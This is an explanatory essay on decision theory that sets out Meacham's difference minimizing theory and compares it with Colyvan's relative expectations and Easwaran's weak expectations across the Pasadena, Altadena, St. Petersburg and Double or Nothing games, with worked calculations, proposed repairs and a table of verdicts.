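# Meacham's difference minimizing theory and the Pasadena, Altadena and St. Petersburg games

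## Why does expected utility fail to rank these games, and what did Colyvan and Easwaran propose?

Decision theory is the study of how to choose between options when the outcomes are uncertain. The philosopher Christopher Meacham proposed difference minimizing theory, in *Difference Minimizing Theory* (2019), to deal with certain gambles that the standard rule of decision theory cannot rank. His theory builds on earlier work by Mark Colyvan and Kenny Easwaran, and its odd-looking construction is mostly a response to problems that their work leaves unsolved.

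Under the standard rule of maximizing expected utility, an act is rationally permissible if no other available act has a higher expected utility. Utility is a number that represents how much the chooser values an outcome. The expected utility of a gamble is the sum of the utilities of its outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. For example, a bet on a fair coin that wins 2 on heads and loses 2 on tails has an expected utility of 1/2 × 2 + 1/2 × (−2) = 0.

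With finitely many outcomes this sum always exists. With infinitely many it may not, so a gamble is said to have an expected utility only if its terms give the same total in every order. Vallentyne and Lauwers (2014), in *Decision theory without finite standard expected value*, test for this by adding up the positive and negative terms separately. If at least one of these totals is finite, the order makes no difference, although the overall sum may be infinite. If both are infinite, the gamble has no expected utility.

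### The four games

In each game, someone tosses a fair coin until it lands tails. The chance of stopping on toss n is 1/2^n, and the payoff, in units of utility, depends only on n.

| Game | Payoff | n = 1 (chance 1/2) | n = 2 (1/4) | n = 3 (1/8) | n = 4 (1/16) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| St. Petersburg | 2^(n−1) | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| Petrograd | 2^(n−1) + 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 9 |
| Pasadena | (−1)^(n−1) × 2^n/n | 2 | −2 | 8/3 | −4 |
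| Altadena | (−1)^(n−1) × 2^n/n + 1 | 3 | −1 | 11/3 | −3 |

The St. Petersburg game goes back to a 1713 letter by Nicolaus Bernoulli. Each toss n adds 1/2^n × 2^(n−1) = 1/2 to the game's expected utility. Since there is no limit on the number of tosses, the expected utility is infinite, even though every possible payoff is finite. Petrograd, which Colyvan invented, also has infinite expected utility.

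Pasadena is worse behaved. Its terms are 1, −1/2, 1/3, −1/4 and so on, and in the order of the tosses their sum approaches ln 2, about 0.69. But now take the same terms and let two negative ones follow each positive one, as in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox*:

1 − 1/2 − 1/4 + 1/3 − 1/6 − 1/8 + 1/5 − 1/10 − 1/12 + ...

When the terms of 1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + ... are reordered so that two negative terms follow each positive one, the series becomes 1 − 1/2 − 1/4 + 1/3 − 1/6 − 1/8 + .... Combining each positive term with the negative term right after it (1 − 1/2 = 1/2, 1/3 − 1/6 = 1/6, 1/5 − 1/10 = 1/10) leaves 1/2 − 1/4 + 1/6 − 1/8 + 1/10 − ..., where each term is half the corresponding term of the original series. The total is therefore (ln 2)/2, about 0.35, instead of ln 2, about 0.69, even though every term still appears exactly once. Using two positive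 terms for each negative one would give 1.5 × ln 2, about 1.04.

A series like this is conditionally convergent. Riemann proved that the terms of such a series can be reordered to give any total. To reach 100, for example, we add positive terms until the sum passes 100, then negative terms until it drops below 100, then positive terms again, and so on. We can always continue because the positive terms alone add up to infinity and the negative terms alone to minus infinity. The terms shrink towards zero, so the overshoots do too.

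Harris Nover and Alan Hájek, who introduced the Pasadena and Altadena games in 2004, argued against treating the order of the tosses as the natural one. They imagined writing each possible payoff on a card, with the toss that earns it, and stacking the cards in order. If someone drops the cards and picks them up in a different order, they still describe the same game completely, so it is hard to see how their order could change what the game is worth.

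### Why having no verdict is a failure

The standard rule permits choosing either Pasadena or Altadena, because neither game has an expected utility and so neither has a higher one. It also permits choosing either Petrograd or St. Petersburg, because both have infinite expected utility. Yet if a single run of tosses settles both games, whoever picks Pasadena over Altadena ends up exactly 1 unit worse off, however the tosses come out. With probability 1 the coin stops and both payoffs are finite, so this comparison doesn't rely on intuitions about infinity, which someone might distrust.

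The axioms behind the rule don't rank these games either. Terrence Fine showed that any finite values for Pasadena, Altadena and St. Petersburg are consistent with the standard axioms, so a person could satisfy every axiom and still value Pasadena above Altadena. In *Complex Expectations*, Hajek and Nover treat this result as a reductio of the standard theory and ask for new axioms.

The problem also affects ordinary choices. If you are choosing between pizza and Chinese food, and each dinner carries a tiny chance of a Pasadena game afterwards, then neither dinner has an expected utility, and the standard rule cannot rank them.

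A better theory should satisfy two principles. *Stochastic Equivalence* holds that two gambles with the same probabilities of the same utilities are either both permissible or both impermissible. For example, it should not matter whether the game is played with a coin or with a die that has three winning faces. *Stochastic Dominance* holds that a gamble is impermissible if another available gamble is at least as likely to reach each level of utility and more likely to reach some. Meacham thinks both principles are about as certain as anything in the theory of rational choice.

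Altadena stochastically dominates Pasadena. For any amount, Altadena is at least as likely as Pasadena to pay that much or more, and for some amounts it is more likely. For example, Altadena pays at least 3 whenever the game stops on an odd toss, which has a chance of 1/2 + 1/8 + 1/32 + ... = 2/3. Pasadena pays at least 3 only when the game stops on an odd toss from the fifth on, which has a chance of 1/24.

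Wilkinson (2026), in *The Unexpected Value of the Future*, applies a weaker form of the principle to these two games. This form ranks one gamble above another only if, for every possible outcome, the first has a strictly higher chance of doing at least as well. Read literally, it does not cover these games, because both have a 1/24 chance of paying at least 6.4, which is one of Pasadena's possible payoffs. The version with "at least as likely" does cover them.

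### Colyvan's relative expectations

Colyvan's idea, published in 2008, was to stop valuing the gambles one at a time. Take the difference between them in each state first, and add up afterwards. A state is a way the world might be, here the number of the toss that ends the game. If state i has probability p_i, and acts A and B yield utilities a_i and b_i in it, then

relative expectation of A over B = p_1(a_1 − b_1) + p_2(a_2 − b_2) + p_3(a_3 − b_3) + ...

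and the chooser should prefer A to B if the result is above zero. For Petrograd over St. Petersburg every difference is 1, so the sum is 1/2 × 1 + 1/4 × 1 + 1/8 × 1 + ... = 1. For Altadena over Pasadena every difference is again 1 and so is the sum. The troublesome parts of the two games have cancelled before anyone tries to add them up.

Relative expectation goes further than dominance reasoning because it can rank games when neither dominates the other. Vallentyne and Lauwers describe a variant of St. Petersburg that pays 0.2 less if the game stops on the first toss and 1 more if it stops later. The relative expectation of the variant is 1/2 × (−0.2) + 1/2 × 1 = 0.4, so it is the better choice, which seems right. They also explain how one infinitely valuable gamble could be worth 0.4 more than another. They claim that the variant is exactly as good as St. Petersburg with 0.4 added to every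 payoff, which doesn't require adding 0.4 to infinity.

Unfortunately the method has three gaps.

Altadena has no relative expectation over Pasadena when the two games run on different coins. A state is then a pair of stopping tosses, one for each coin, and the differences no longer cancel. Consider only the states in which the Altadena coin stops on the first toss, so that Altadena pays 3. The probability that the Altadena coin does this and the Pasadena coin stops on toss n is 1/2^(n+1). When n is even, Pasadena loses 2^n/n, so the difference is 3 + 2^n/n, and multiplying it by the probability gives a term greater than 1/(2n). These terms add up to infinity. When n is odd, Pasadena wins 2^n/n, and the terms add up to minus infinity. The sum over all states is therefore undefined, although Altadena is surely no less attractive for having its own coin.

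Colyvan and Hájek later suggested a repair that pairs states with the same probability, such as "the first coin stops on toss 3" and "the second coin stops on toss 3". Meacham objects that the chooser need not divide the possibilities this way. The repair also fails if one coin is very slightly biased, because the probabilities no longer match, even though a bias that small should make no real difference to what one should do.

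The second gap appears when acts change the probabilities of the states. In Meacham's example, you choose between two bets on a coin that a friend, Smith, will toss. The big bet wins 2 on tails and loses 2 on heads, and the small bet wins 1 on tails and loses 1 on heads. If you take the big bet, Smith will hear of it and toss a coin with a two-thirds chance of tails; otherwise Smith tosses a fair one. Ordinary expected utility handles this easily: the big bet is worth 2/3 × 2 − 1/3 × 2 = 2/3 and the small bet is worth 0. Colyvan's formula fails because it needs one probability for tails, and here there are two. Meacham notes that the problem disappears on causal decision theory, which assesses acts by their effects and not by what they are evidence for. But Meacham would rather not make the solution depend on the dispute between causal and evidential decision theory.

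The third gap is the comparison between the Pasadena game and doing nothing. Doing nothing pays 0 in every state, so the differences are Pasadena's payoffs, and their sum again depends on the order in which they are added. Meacham regards this gap as the mildest of the three because the right answer is far from obvious. In *Making Ado Without Expectations*, Colyvan and Hájek concede that relative expectation theory does not solve all the relevant problems.

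### Easwaran's weak expectations

Easwaran tried to assign a value to the Pasadena game by itself. *Strong and weak expectations* (Easwaran 2008) suggests in its abstract that "it might be reasonable" to let the long-run payout of repeated plays constrain the value of a single play.

For an ordinary gamble, the average payoff over many independent plays converges to the expected utility, in both a strong and a weak sense. In the strong sense, the running average over a single endless series of plays converges to that number with probability 1. In the weak sense, called convergence in probability, the chance that the average of N plays misses the number by more than any given margin, however small, goes to zero as N grows.

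Pasadena's average converges in the weak sense only. With probability 1 the running average will, sooner or later, climb above any height you like and sink below any depth, because enormous payoffs keep turning up. But they turn up so seldom that at any number of plays fixed in advance, if it is large enough, the average is very probably close to ln 2. That number is Pasadena's weak expectation. (A player who may stop whenever she likes can wait for one of the upward jumps and leave with as much profit as she wants, so it matters that the number of plays is fixed beforehand.)

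Why ln 2, and not one of the other totals? A gamble has a finite weak expectation v exactly when it meets two conditions, which Vallentyne and Lauwers take from the textbooks on probability:

- *Thin tails.* The product of x and the chance of a payoff larger than x in size goes to zero as x grows.
- *A limit.* If payoffs larger than x in size count as zero, the expected utility of what is left approaches v as x grows.

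The first condition ensures that in x plays there is almost certainly no payoff larger than x, so leaving such payoffs out does no harm. The Pasadena game meets this condition because the chance of a payoff larger than 2^n/n is 1/2^n (for n of 2 or more), and the product of the two is 1/n, which shrinks to zero. The second condition is met because Pasadena's payoffs grow in size with the number of tosses, apart from a tie between the first two. A cutoff therefore keeps the payoffs from shorter runs of tosses and drops the rest, leaving an expectation of 1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − ... up to some point, which approaches ln 2 as the cutoff rises. The terms are again added in toss order, this time because it is also the order of increasing size.

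The St. Petersburg game fails this test because its average payoff has no finite number to approach. The chance of a payoff above 2^(n−1) is 1/2^n, so multiplying 2^(n−1) by that chance gives 1/2 for every n. If only the outcomes that end within the first n tosses are counted, the expected utility is n/2, which grows without limit.

Weak expectations settle two comparisons that Colyvan's proposal leaves open. Altadena's weak expectation is 1 + ln 2 and Pasadena's is ln 2, so Altadena is better than Pasadena whether the games use the same coin tosses or separate ones. Pasadena is also better than doing nothing, which has a value of 0.

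### Principal values

Easwaran's *Principal Values and Weak Expectations* (2014) keeps the cutoff but drops the repeated plays. A gamble's principal value is the limit, as n grows, of its expected utility counting only payoffs between −n and n. The Pasadena game's principal value is again ln 2.

Without the thin-tails condition, though, adding a constant to every payoff can leave a game with no principal value. Consider a symmetric version of St. Petersburg, from Vallentyne and Lauwers, which pays 4 or −4 with probability 1/4 each, 8 or −8 with probability 1/8 each, and so on. Every cutoff leaves a sum of 0, so the principal value is 0. If we add 1 to every payoff, the principal value should become 1. With the cutoff at 100, the sum is about 0.97. But a cutoff of 127 includes the payoff of −127 without its partner of 129, and the sum falls to about −0.02. At 129 it is back to 0.98. The same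 thing happens around every power of 2, so the shifted game has no principal value. This is a problem because the zero of a utility scale is a matter of convention.

Easwaran's remedy is a condition called stable tails. Let T(x) be x times the probability of a payoff larger than x in absolute value. Thin tails required T(x) to go to zero as x grows. Stable tails requires only that, for some small positive ε, the difference T(n − ε) − T(n + ε) goes to zero as n grows. This means that the probability of a payoff whose absolute value is within ε of the cutoff n must shrink faster than 1/n. If a gamble has stable tails, adding a constant to every payoff adds the same constant to its principal value.

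Every gamble with thin tails also has stable tails, but some gambles have stable tails without having thin ones. One example is the Agnesi game, which Wilkinson discusses. It yields any real number v with probability density 1/(π(1 + v²)), a bell-like curve around 0. T(x) approaches 2/π, about 0.64, so the tails are not thin and the game has no weak expectation. The average of a million plays is just as spread out as a single play. But T hardly changes between neighbouring values of x, so the tails are stable, and the principal value is 0.

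Neither measure can distinguish Petrograd from St. Petersburg. For both games, the expected utility tends to infinity as the cutoff rises, and the average payoff grows without limit. One has to compare the two games directly, as Colyvan does, to see Petrograd's extra unit.

### Is the long run a guide to a single play?

Easwaran defends weak expectations by pointing out that someone who repeatedly plays a game at a price slightly above its weak expectation will very probably end up behind. Easwaran concludes that the weak expectation should also guide someone who will play only once.

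Alexander (2011) criticizes that inference in *Expectations and choiceworthiness*, using a modified Pasadena game to argue that a weak expectation can be a very poor measure of what one play is worth, and that nobody should use it to price a single play without further information.

In the same year, Sprenger and Heesen, in *The Bounded Strength of Weak Expectations*, attacked the inference. Convergence in probability guarantees only that the average of many plays will be near ln 2 except with some small probability ε. To get advice from this, the player has to ignore whatever happens in the exceptional cases. But if that is allowed, the player could instead ignore the worst averages, with a total probability below ε. The remaining averages would have a floor but no ceiling, and their expected utility would be infinite. Ignoring the best averages instead would make it minus infinity. The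 player can therefore get almost any price for the game by choosing what to ignore, which is close to the original problem of choosing an order. Sprenger and Heesen argue that trimming both ends evenly doesn't help, because it assumes what is in dispute, that one way of trimming is privileged.

This criticism of the step from many plays to one seems right. It shows that long-run results do not establish ln 2 as the value of Pasadena, but not that ln 2 is wrong. It also bears on principal values, which by definition trim both ends evenly. Sprenger and Heesen would give up unlimited utility. They prove that if utility has an upper and a lower bound, people with quite different utility functions will come to agree on ln 2 as the price of the *average* of many Pasadena games, though they may still disagree about the price of a single game.

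Easwaran has been more cautious than the critics sometimes suggest. Sprenger and Heesen acknowledge that Easwaran's 2008 paper reaches no final verdict, and according to Meacham, Easwaran is also agnostic about principal values because he lacks a principled argument for them.

### Combining the two

Colyvan's and Easwaran's methods each work where the other fails, so it is natural to combine them, as Lauwers and Vallentyne did in a 2016 article. The 2014 discussion paper already sets out the combined method in full. They compare two gambles by taking the differences state by state, as Colyvan does, and then finding the weak expectation of the gamble made up of those differences.

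Some comparisons need both Colyvan's differences and Easwaran's weak expectation. Suppose one game pays the St. Petersburg payoff plus the Pasadena payoff for each outcome (3, 0, 20/3, 4 and so on), and the other is plain St. Petersburg. Both weak expectations are infinite, so Easwaran's measure cannot rank the games. The differences between them are Pasadena's payoffs, so Colyvan's sum does not exist. But the differences have a weak expectation of ln 2, and Vallentyne and Lauwers conclude that the first game is worth ln 2 more.

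Lauwers and Vallentyne also allow for comparisons that don't yield a single number. If we keep the sizes of Pasadena's payoffs but change their signs, the sums under larger and larger cutoffs can oscillate between 0 and 1 forever. Such a game has no weak expectation, but it still seems reasonable to say that it is worth at least 0 and at most 1, and they assign it the interval from 0 to 1. Vallentyne finds finite weak expectations compelling as a measure of value, but Lauwers does so only for gambles with a single stage.

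The combined theory still compares gambles state by state and assumes that the choice of act doesn't change the probabilities of states, so it can't handle Smith's coin. It also can't rank some games played on separate coins. Altadena now beats Pasadena by 1 on separate coins, since the average difference over many plays approaches 1. But if Petrograd is played on one coin and St. Petersburg on another, the difference is 1 plus the gap between two independent St. Petersburg games. That gap is as likely to be negative as positive, so its average can't diverge to infinity, and its tails are too fat for a finite weak expectation. The combined theory therefore doesn't rank these two games, although Petrograd stochastically dominates St. Petersburg exactly as it did on a shared coin.

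Lauwers and Vallentyne are willing to accept gaps of this kind and to give up both stochastic principles. Meacham is not, and instead ignores the states when comparing two gambles, matching their outcomes by rank from worst to best.

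## How does difference minimizing theory compare two gambles?

Meacham's procedure uses only the utilities a gamble can yield and their probabilities. It has four steps:

1. Sort each gamble's outcomes from worst to best. Ties can go in either order.
2. Lay the sorted outcomes along a line from 0 to 1, and give each a width equal to its probability. The height at each point x is the utility there, and the function that gives this height is the gamble's quantile function, Q(x).
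3. At each x, subtract one gamble's height from the other's.
4. Multiply each difference by the width over which it holds, and add up the results.

In the St. Petersburg game, the payoff of 1 covers the line from 0 to 1/2, the payoff of 2 covers it from 1/2 to 3/4, and so on. So Q(0.25) is 1 and Q(0.66) is 2. Petrograd's quantile function is 1 higher everywhere, so Petrograd comes out better by 1. As a formula,

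value of A over B = ∫₀¹ (Q_A(x) − Q_B(x)) dx

This integral is the area where A is ahead minus the area where B is ahead. If only one area is infinite, the value is plus or minus infinity. If both are, it is undefined. In the basic version of the theory, an act is permissible unless some other available act has a positive value over it.

Meacham mostly works with a sum over the stretches on which both quantile functions are flat. (As written, this sum omits the lowest stretch, because Meacham doesn't include 0 among the points that cut the line. Adding 0 fixes this.) The integral is simpler and also covers continuous gambles such as the Agnesi game. Wilkinson also uses the integral, and credits the rule to Colyvan and Hájek as well as to Meacham.

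This works even when a gamble has no worst or best outcome. Pasadena has neither, but every point strictly between 0 and 1 still has a definite height. Its losses have a total probability of 1/3, so they fill the line from 0 to 1/3, with larger losses closer to 0. The payoff of 2 runs from 1/3 to 5/6, the payoff of 8/3 runs from 5/6 to 23/24, and larger wins lie closer to 1.

### Why match by rank?

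Meacham sorts the outcomes because this keeps the differences small. Suppose A pays 0 or 10 and B pays 1 or 11, each with probability 1/2. Matching by rank pairs 0 with 1 and 10 with 11, so A always pays 1 less than B. If we pair 0 with 11 and 10 with 1, A pays 11 less half the time and 9 more the other half. Both pairings give an average difference of −1. But the total area between the gambles, counting differences in either direction as positive, is 1 when we match by rank and 10 with the other pairing.

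The extra area cancels when there are finitely many outcomes, but with infinitely many it can become infinite on both sides, and then there is no sum. This is why Colyvan's method failed for Altadena and Pasadena played on separate coins, where it pairs every outcome of one coin with every outcome of the other.

No pairing leaves a smaller area than matching by rank. This is a standard result in optimal transport, the mathematics of turning one distribution into another with as little movement as possible. *A Brief History of Fréchet Distances* (2026) proves it for distributions with finite averages, and *Why the 1-Wasserstein distance is the area between the two marginal CDFs* (De Angelis and Gray, 2021) gives a short explanation. The argument takes one level of utility at a time. Suppose A has a 60% chance of paying more than 5 and B has a 50% chance. However we pair the outcomes, A pays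 more than 5 and B does not in at least 10% of cases. Matching by rank gives exactly 10%, and B never pays more than 5 unless A does too, because the best outcomes of each are paired together. The gap between two paired payoffs is the range of levels between them, so we get the area by adding up, over all levels, the percentage of cases in which only one gamble pays more than that level. No term in this sum is negative, so the argument also works for games without finite averages.

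It also shows that, under any pairing, the probability that only A is above 5 exceeds the probability that only B is above 5 by the same 10 percentage points. So if some pairing leaves at least one side's area finite, matching by rank does too, and it gives the same value. In particular, the basic version agrees with Colyvan's relative expectation whenever that expectation exists.

This is a better defence of the basic version than Meacham's, which is that a smaller area means fewer comparisons between infinite areas. A rule that ranks more gambles might rank more of them wrongly. But no rival pairing can produce a competing answer here, whereas reordering Pasadena's terms could change their total. The choice of pairing also doesn't depend on measuring differences by area. According to *Statistical optimal transport* (2024), the same pairing is optimal for squared differences and for any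 other strictly convex function of the difference.

Although a rule that compares options in pairs might rank them in a circle, the basic version of the theory cannot, because a gamble has the same quantile function in every comparison. For example, if A beats B by 1 and B beats C by 2, then A beats C by 3.

### Three comparisons

Playing Altadena and Pasadena on different coins rather than the same one doesn't change either game's quantile function. Altadena's is Pasadena's raised by 1, so Altadena is better by 1 according to difference minimizing theory.

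Colyvan and Hájek's pairing of equally likely states also gives this result, though Meacham objects that it fails if one coin is slightly biased. Ranks can always be paired, but the basic version of difference minimizing theory has a similar problem. If Altadena's coin has a 49% chance of heads, long runs are rare enough to give Altadena an ordinary expected utility of about 1.71. Pasadena still uses a fair coin and has no expected utility. Both areas between the two gambles are infinite, so the basic version gives no verdict.

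The full version, explained below, ranks Altadena higher by about 1.02 in this case. With a 51% chance of heads, it doesn't rank the games either, because the terms of Altadena's sum alternate in sign and eventually grow without limit.

Perhaps Meacham asked for too much. A small bias in the coin makes a large difference in games like these. At a 49% chance of heads, the expected utility of the St. Petersburg game is 25.5 instead of infinity.

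**The big bet against the small bet.** Colyvan's formula could not handle Smith's coin, because the bet you take changes its chance of tails (2/3 with the big bet, 1/2 with the small one). Meacham instead builds each quantile function from the probabilities given the act in question:

| Stretch of the line | Width | Big bet | Small bet | Width × difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1/3 | 1/3 | −2 | −1 | −1/3 |
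| 1/3 to 1/2 | 1/6 | 2 | −1 | 1/2 |
| 1/2 to 1 | 1/2 | 2 | 1 | 1/2 |

The total is 2/3, which is also the ordinary difference in expected utility. The formula uses probabilities given the act, as evidential decision theory does, but Meacham notes that a causal decision theorist can easily adapt it.

**St. Petersburg against Pasadena.** Between 1/3 and 1/2 on the line, Pasadena pays 2 and St. Petersburg pays 1. Between 1/2 and 3/4 both pay 2. Everywhere else St. Petersburg pays more; just above 7/8, for example, it pays 8 and Pasadena pays 8/3. Pasadena's lead has an area of 1/6 and St. Petersburg's is infinite, so the theory ranks St. Petersburg as infinitely better. Colyvan's method gives the same result if both games use the same coin, but doesn't rank them if they use different ones.

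### The full version

Like Colyvan's method, the basic version cannot compare Pasadena with doing nothing, because the differences are Pasadena's own payoffs. To handle such cases, Meacham applies Easwaran's principal values to the differences. The total for a cutoff n includes only the differences on stretches of the line where the two gambles differ by at most n. If the totals approach a finite number as n grows, and the differences have stable tails, that number is the value of one gamble over the other. If the totals go to plus or minus infinity, that is the value even if the tails are unstable. Meacham waives the condition here because St. Petersburg, which should count as infinitely better than nothing, has unstable tails.

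For Pasadena against nothing, the totals are the ones that define Pasadena's principal value, so Pasadena is better than nothing by ln 2.

Some running totals never converge, as in Lauwers and Vallentyne's game, which changes the signs of some of Pasadena's payoffs. In Meacham's version, called Varying Pasadena, the payoffs are positive until another positive term would push the running total above 2, then negative until another negative term would pull it below 1, and the pattern repeats. The payoffs begin 2, 2, 8/3, −4, −6.4, and the running totals are 1, 1.5, 1.83, 1.58 and 1.38. The sizes of the terms add up to infinity, so the total moves up and down between 1 and 2 forever.

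Varying Pasadena has no definite value over doing nothing, so without a further rule the theory would permit both, even though every total from some point on is in the game's favour. Meacham therefore says that the value of A over B "floats above 0" if it is a definite positive value (infinity included), or if the differences have stable tails and every total beyond some cutoff is positive. An act is permissible unless the value of some other available act over it floats above 0. This makes Varying Pasadena obligatory when the alternative is doing nothing. Lauwers and Vallentyne's intervals would also show how much better the game is, but Meacham only needs to know which acts are permissible.

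As written, the rule can break exact ties. Suppose you toss a fair coin until it lands tails. You win 2 if it does so on the first toss, and otherwise you lose 1 for each heads. The expected utility is 1 − (1/4 + 2/8 + 3/16 + ...) = 1 − 1 = 0, so the game should be exactly as good as doing nothing. But every cutoff leaves out some of the losses. At a cutoff of 10 the total is about 0.006, and at higher cutoffs it shrinks towards 0 but always stays above it. The theory therefore forbids doing nothing, which contradicts ordinary expected utility in a case where nothing is infinite or undefined. Requiring the totals to stay above some fixed positive number would solve the problem, and Varying Pasadena would still pass, since its totals never fall below 1.

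Meacham treats both additions, principal values and the rule for totals that never settle, as optional, so one can add either, both or neither to the basic version. This seems right, because the additions have weaker support. The basic version doesn't depend on the order of summing, but the verdict on the Pasadena game against nothing depends on cutting off gains and losses at the same size, and Meacham has no principled argument for doing so.

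### A slip in the stable-tails condition

Meacham's definition of stable tails for a pair of gambles, A and B, needs a correction. Under this definition, the pair has stable tails if a third gamble, which pays A's payoff minus B's in each state, has stable tails. This brings back the state-by-state differences that the theory was meant to avoid.

Meacham compares the St. Petersburg game with Double or Nothing, which adds a fair toss at the end that either doubles the payoff or reduces it to 0. Double or Nothing pays 0 with probability 1/2, 2 with probability 1/4, 4 with probability 1/8 and so on. Once the payoffs are sorted, the games differ only on the lower half of the line, where St. Petersburg pays 1 and Double or Nothing pays 0. The area between them is 1/2, the value Meacham gives.

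State by state, however, St. Petersburg beats Double or Nothing by its whole payoff if the last toss goes badly and trails by the same amount if it goes well. The imagined gamble therefore pays 2^(n−1) or −2^(n−1), each with probability 1/2^(n+1). Whenever the cutoff passes one of these sizes, the cutoff times the probability of a payoff larger in absolute value drops by 2^(n−1) × 1/2^n = 1/2. The drops never shrink, so the tails are unstable. On a literal reading, the value is undefined and Double or Nothing is permissible.

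That reading would also violate Stochastic Equivalence. A version of Double or Nothing could drop the last toss and pay 0 if the coin stops on the first toss and the St. Petersburg payoff otherwise. Each payoff would have the same probability as before. But this version differs from St. Petersburg by only 1 or 0 in each state, so it passes the test and St. Petersburg beats it by 1/2. It would therefore be impermissible, while the original version would be permissible.

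The repair is to test the differences between the sorted outcomes, Q_A(x) − Q_B(x). Meacham presumably intended this, since the paper's arguments for the two stochastic principles use only quantile functions. Those arguments work with the repair. Gambles with the same probabilities of the same utilities have the same quantile function, so they do equally well in every comparison. If A stochastically dominates B, then A's quantile function is never lower than B's and is higher somewhere. Raising the cutoff can then only increase the total, which approaches a positive number or infinity. If the limit is finite, the tails are thin and therefore stable.

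### The verdicts side by side

Vallentyne and Lauwers valued a game that pays both the St. Petersburg and Pasadena payoffs at ln 2 more than St. Petersburg alone. Sorting changes the order of only the first six outcomes of the combined game. From the seventh toss on, both games' payoffs rise with the number of tosses, so the differences by rank are again Pasadena's payoffs. The basic version gives no value for the difference, but the full version also gives ln 2.

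The table shows how much better the first gamble is than the second according to each theory. A dash means the theory does not rank them. Colyvan's column uses the 2008 theory, extended to allow infinite values as Meacham does, and Easwaran's uses principal values. The last column includes the repairs to the tie-breaking rule and the stable-tails condition.

| Comparison | Expected utility | Colyvan | Easwaran | Basic version | Full version |
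|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altadena against Pasadena, same coin | – | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Altadena against Pasadena, different coins | – | – | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Petrograd against St. Petersburg, same coin | – | 1 | – | 1 | 1 |
| Petrograd against St. Petersburg, different coins | – | – | – | 1 | 1 |
| Big bet against small bet | 2/3 | – | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| St. Petersburg against Pasadena, same coin | – | ∞ | ∞ | ∞ | ∞ |
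| St. Petersburg against Double or Nothing | – | – | – | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Pasadena against nothing | – | – | ln 2 | – | ln 2 |
| Varying Pasadena against nothing | – | – | – | – | better, by no definite amount |
| St. Petersburg plus Pasadena against St. Petersburg, same coin | – | – | – | – | ln 2 |

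## Do its verdicts on double-or-nothing bets count against the theory?

Difference minimizing theory satisfies both stochastic principles because it compares gambles only by their quantile functions. Meacham counts this in the theory's favour. Others think infinite gambles refute the two principles. If so, those gambles also refute the theory. Their main example is a bet that looks fair.

### A fair bet that the theory forbids

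In Double or Nothing, you double your St. Petersburg prize if the last toss lands heads and lose it if it lands tails. This toss is fair whatever the prize is. If you have won 8, for example, you end up with 16 or 0, with equal chances. So it seems you may take the bet or leave it.

But the bet leaves the chance of every payoff of 2 or more unchanged. To end up with 8, for example, you need a prize of 4 and then heads, which is exactly as likely as winning 8 without the bet. The only change is that a 1/2 chance of 1 becomes a 1/2 chance of 0. St. Petersburg therefore stochastically dominates Double or Nothing, and the theory forbids the bet by a margin of 1/2.

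Capping the game shows where this 1/2 comes from. Suppose the game stops after ten tosses and pays nothing if none of them is tails. The top prize is then 512. The bet raises it to 1,024, with a chance of 1/2,048. This new top prize adds 1/2 to the expected utility, which makes up for the 1/2 lost at the bottom. With a higher cap, the new top prize is larger and less likely, but it still adds 1/2. The uncapped game has no top prize, so nothing makes up for the loss. The bet looks fair if you think of St. Petersburg as the game that the capped games approach, but not if you go by the chances of the final payoffs.

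The conflict is sharper if anyone who takes the bet gets an extra 0.4, win or lose. The bet is then better than fair at every prize, so once you know your prize, the theory requires you to take it. But before the first toss, the theory ranks the bet 0.1 below St. Petersburg and forbids you to commit to it.

A mirror-image bet, Nothing or Double, doubles the prize on tails and loses it on heads. It has the same chances of the same payoffs as Double or Nothing, so it also falls 1/2 short of St. Petersburg. However the coin lands, one bet pays twice the prize and the other pays 0, so the average of the two bets is the St. Petersburg game itself, which beats each of them by 1/2. Averaging the payoffs is different from tossing a coin to decide which bet to take, which would still leave you 1/2 short. Someone averse to risk might prefer the average because it is safer, but Meacham can't appeal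 to this, since the theory is neutral about risk.

### What do the critics offer instead?

The case against the stochastic principles rests on how we usually judge a gamble with several stages, which is to start from the end. If the last toss is fair at every prize, we can replace it with the prize, and what remains is plain St. Petersburg. This reasoning works for every finite gamble, but a theory that forbids Double or Nothing has to reject it for some infinite ones. Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane raised a case of this kind in *Preference for Equivalent Random Variables* (2009). Meacham says that Vallentyne and Lauwers relied on their work, and on a related case from the philosopher James Joyce, when they rejected both principles in 2016.

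Rejecting the principles doesn't make the bet fair, however. The state-by-state theory of Vallentyne and Lauwers doesn't rank the bet against St. Petersburg, because the bet's average gain or loss over many plays never converges. Making every outcome of the bet 100 units worse wouldn't change that. Vallentyne and Lauwers also discuss the two mirror-image bets, at twice the stakes, and conclude that they are incomparable rather than equally good. On this view, a bonus of 100 for betting on heads gives you no reason to prefer heads to tails. That seems at least as hard to accept as a ban on Double or Nothing.

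In a note to their 2014 draft, they credit Seidenfeld and colleagues with showing that one gamble can strictly dominate another that has the same probabilities of the same payoffs. No such pair can exist if strict dominance means paying at least as much in every state and more in some. If A never pays less than B and sometimes pays more, then there is some amount that A is more likely than B to reach, so the probabilities differ. If such a pair did exist, Stochastic Equivalence would have to be rejected.

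Meacham gives an example that comes close. One gamble pays 0 with probability 1/2, 8 or −8 with probability 1/8 each, 32 or −32 with probability 1/16 each, and so on. In the same states, another pays −2, then 0 or −16, then 16 or −48, and so on. Multiplying each payoff by its probability gives every integer exactly once for both gambles, even though the first pays more in every state. A rule that looked only at these products would rank the gambles as equal. Stochastic Equivalence doesn't imply this, because the two gambles don't give the same payoffs with the same probabilities.

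In *Is Evaluative Compositionality a Requirement of Rationality?* (2014), the philosopher Nicholas Smith denies that the value of a bet must depend only on the probabilities and utilities of its outcomes. But as Meacham points out, Smith rejects the stochastic principles because they conflict with his own proposal. This gives people who don't already accept that proposal little reason to reject the principles.

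### Why keep the principles?

Meacham's main argument is that only probabilities and utilities seem relevant to prudence. Suppose you care only about money. To choose between two acts, you need to know how much money each might bring you and how likely each amount is. If both acts offer the same amounts with the same probabilities, it is hard to see how the payout mechanism, the shape of the decision tree or your past plans could make one permissible and the other not.

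Stochastic Dominance also has support from outside this debate. Tarsney (2018) proposes it as a general decision theory in *Exceeding Expectations*, arguing that if people are uncertain enough about the background value of their options, the principle captures most of what is plausible in expected utility reasoning and avoids most of its pitfalls.

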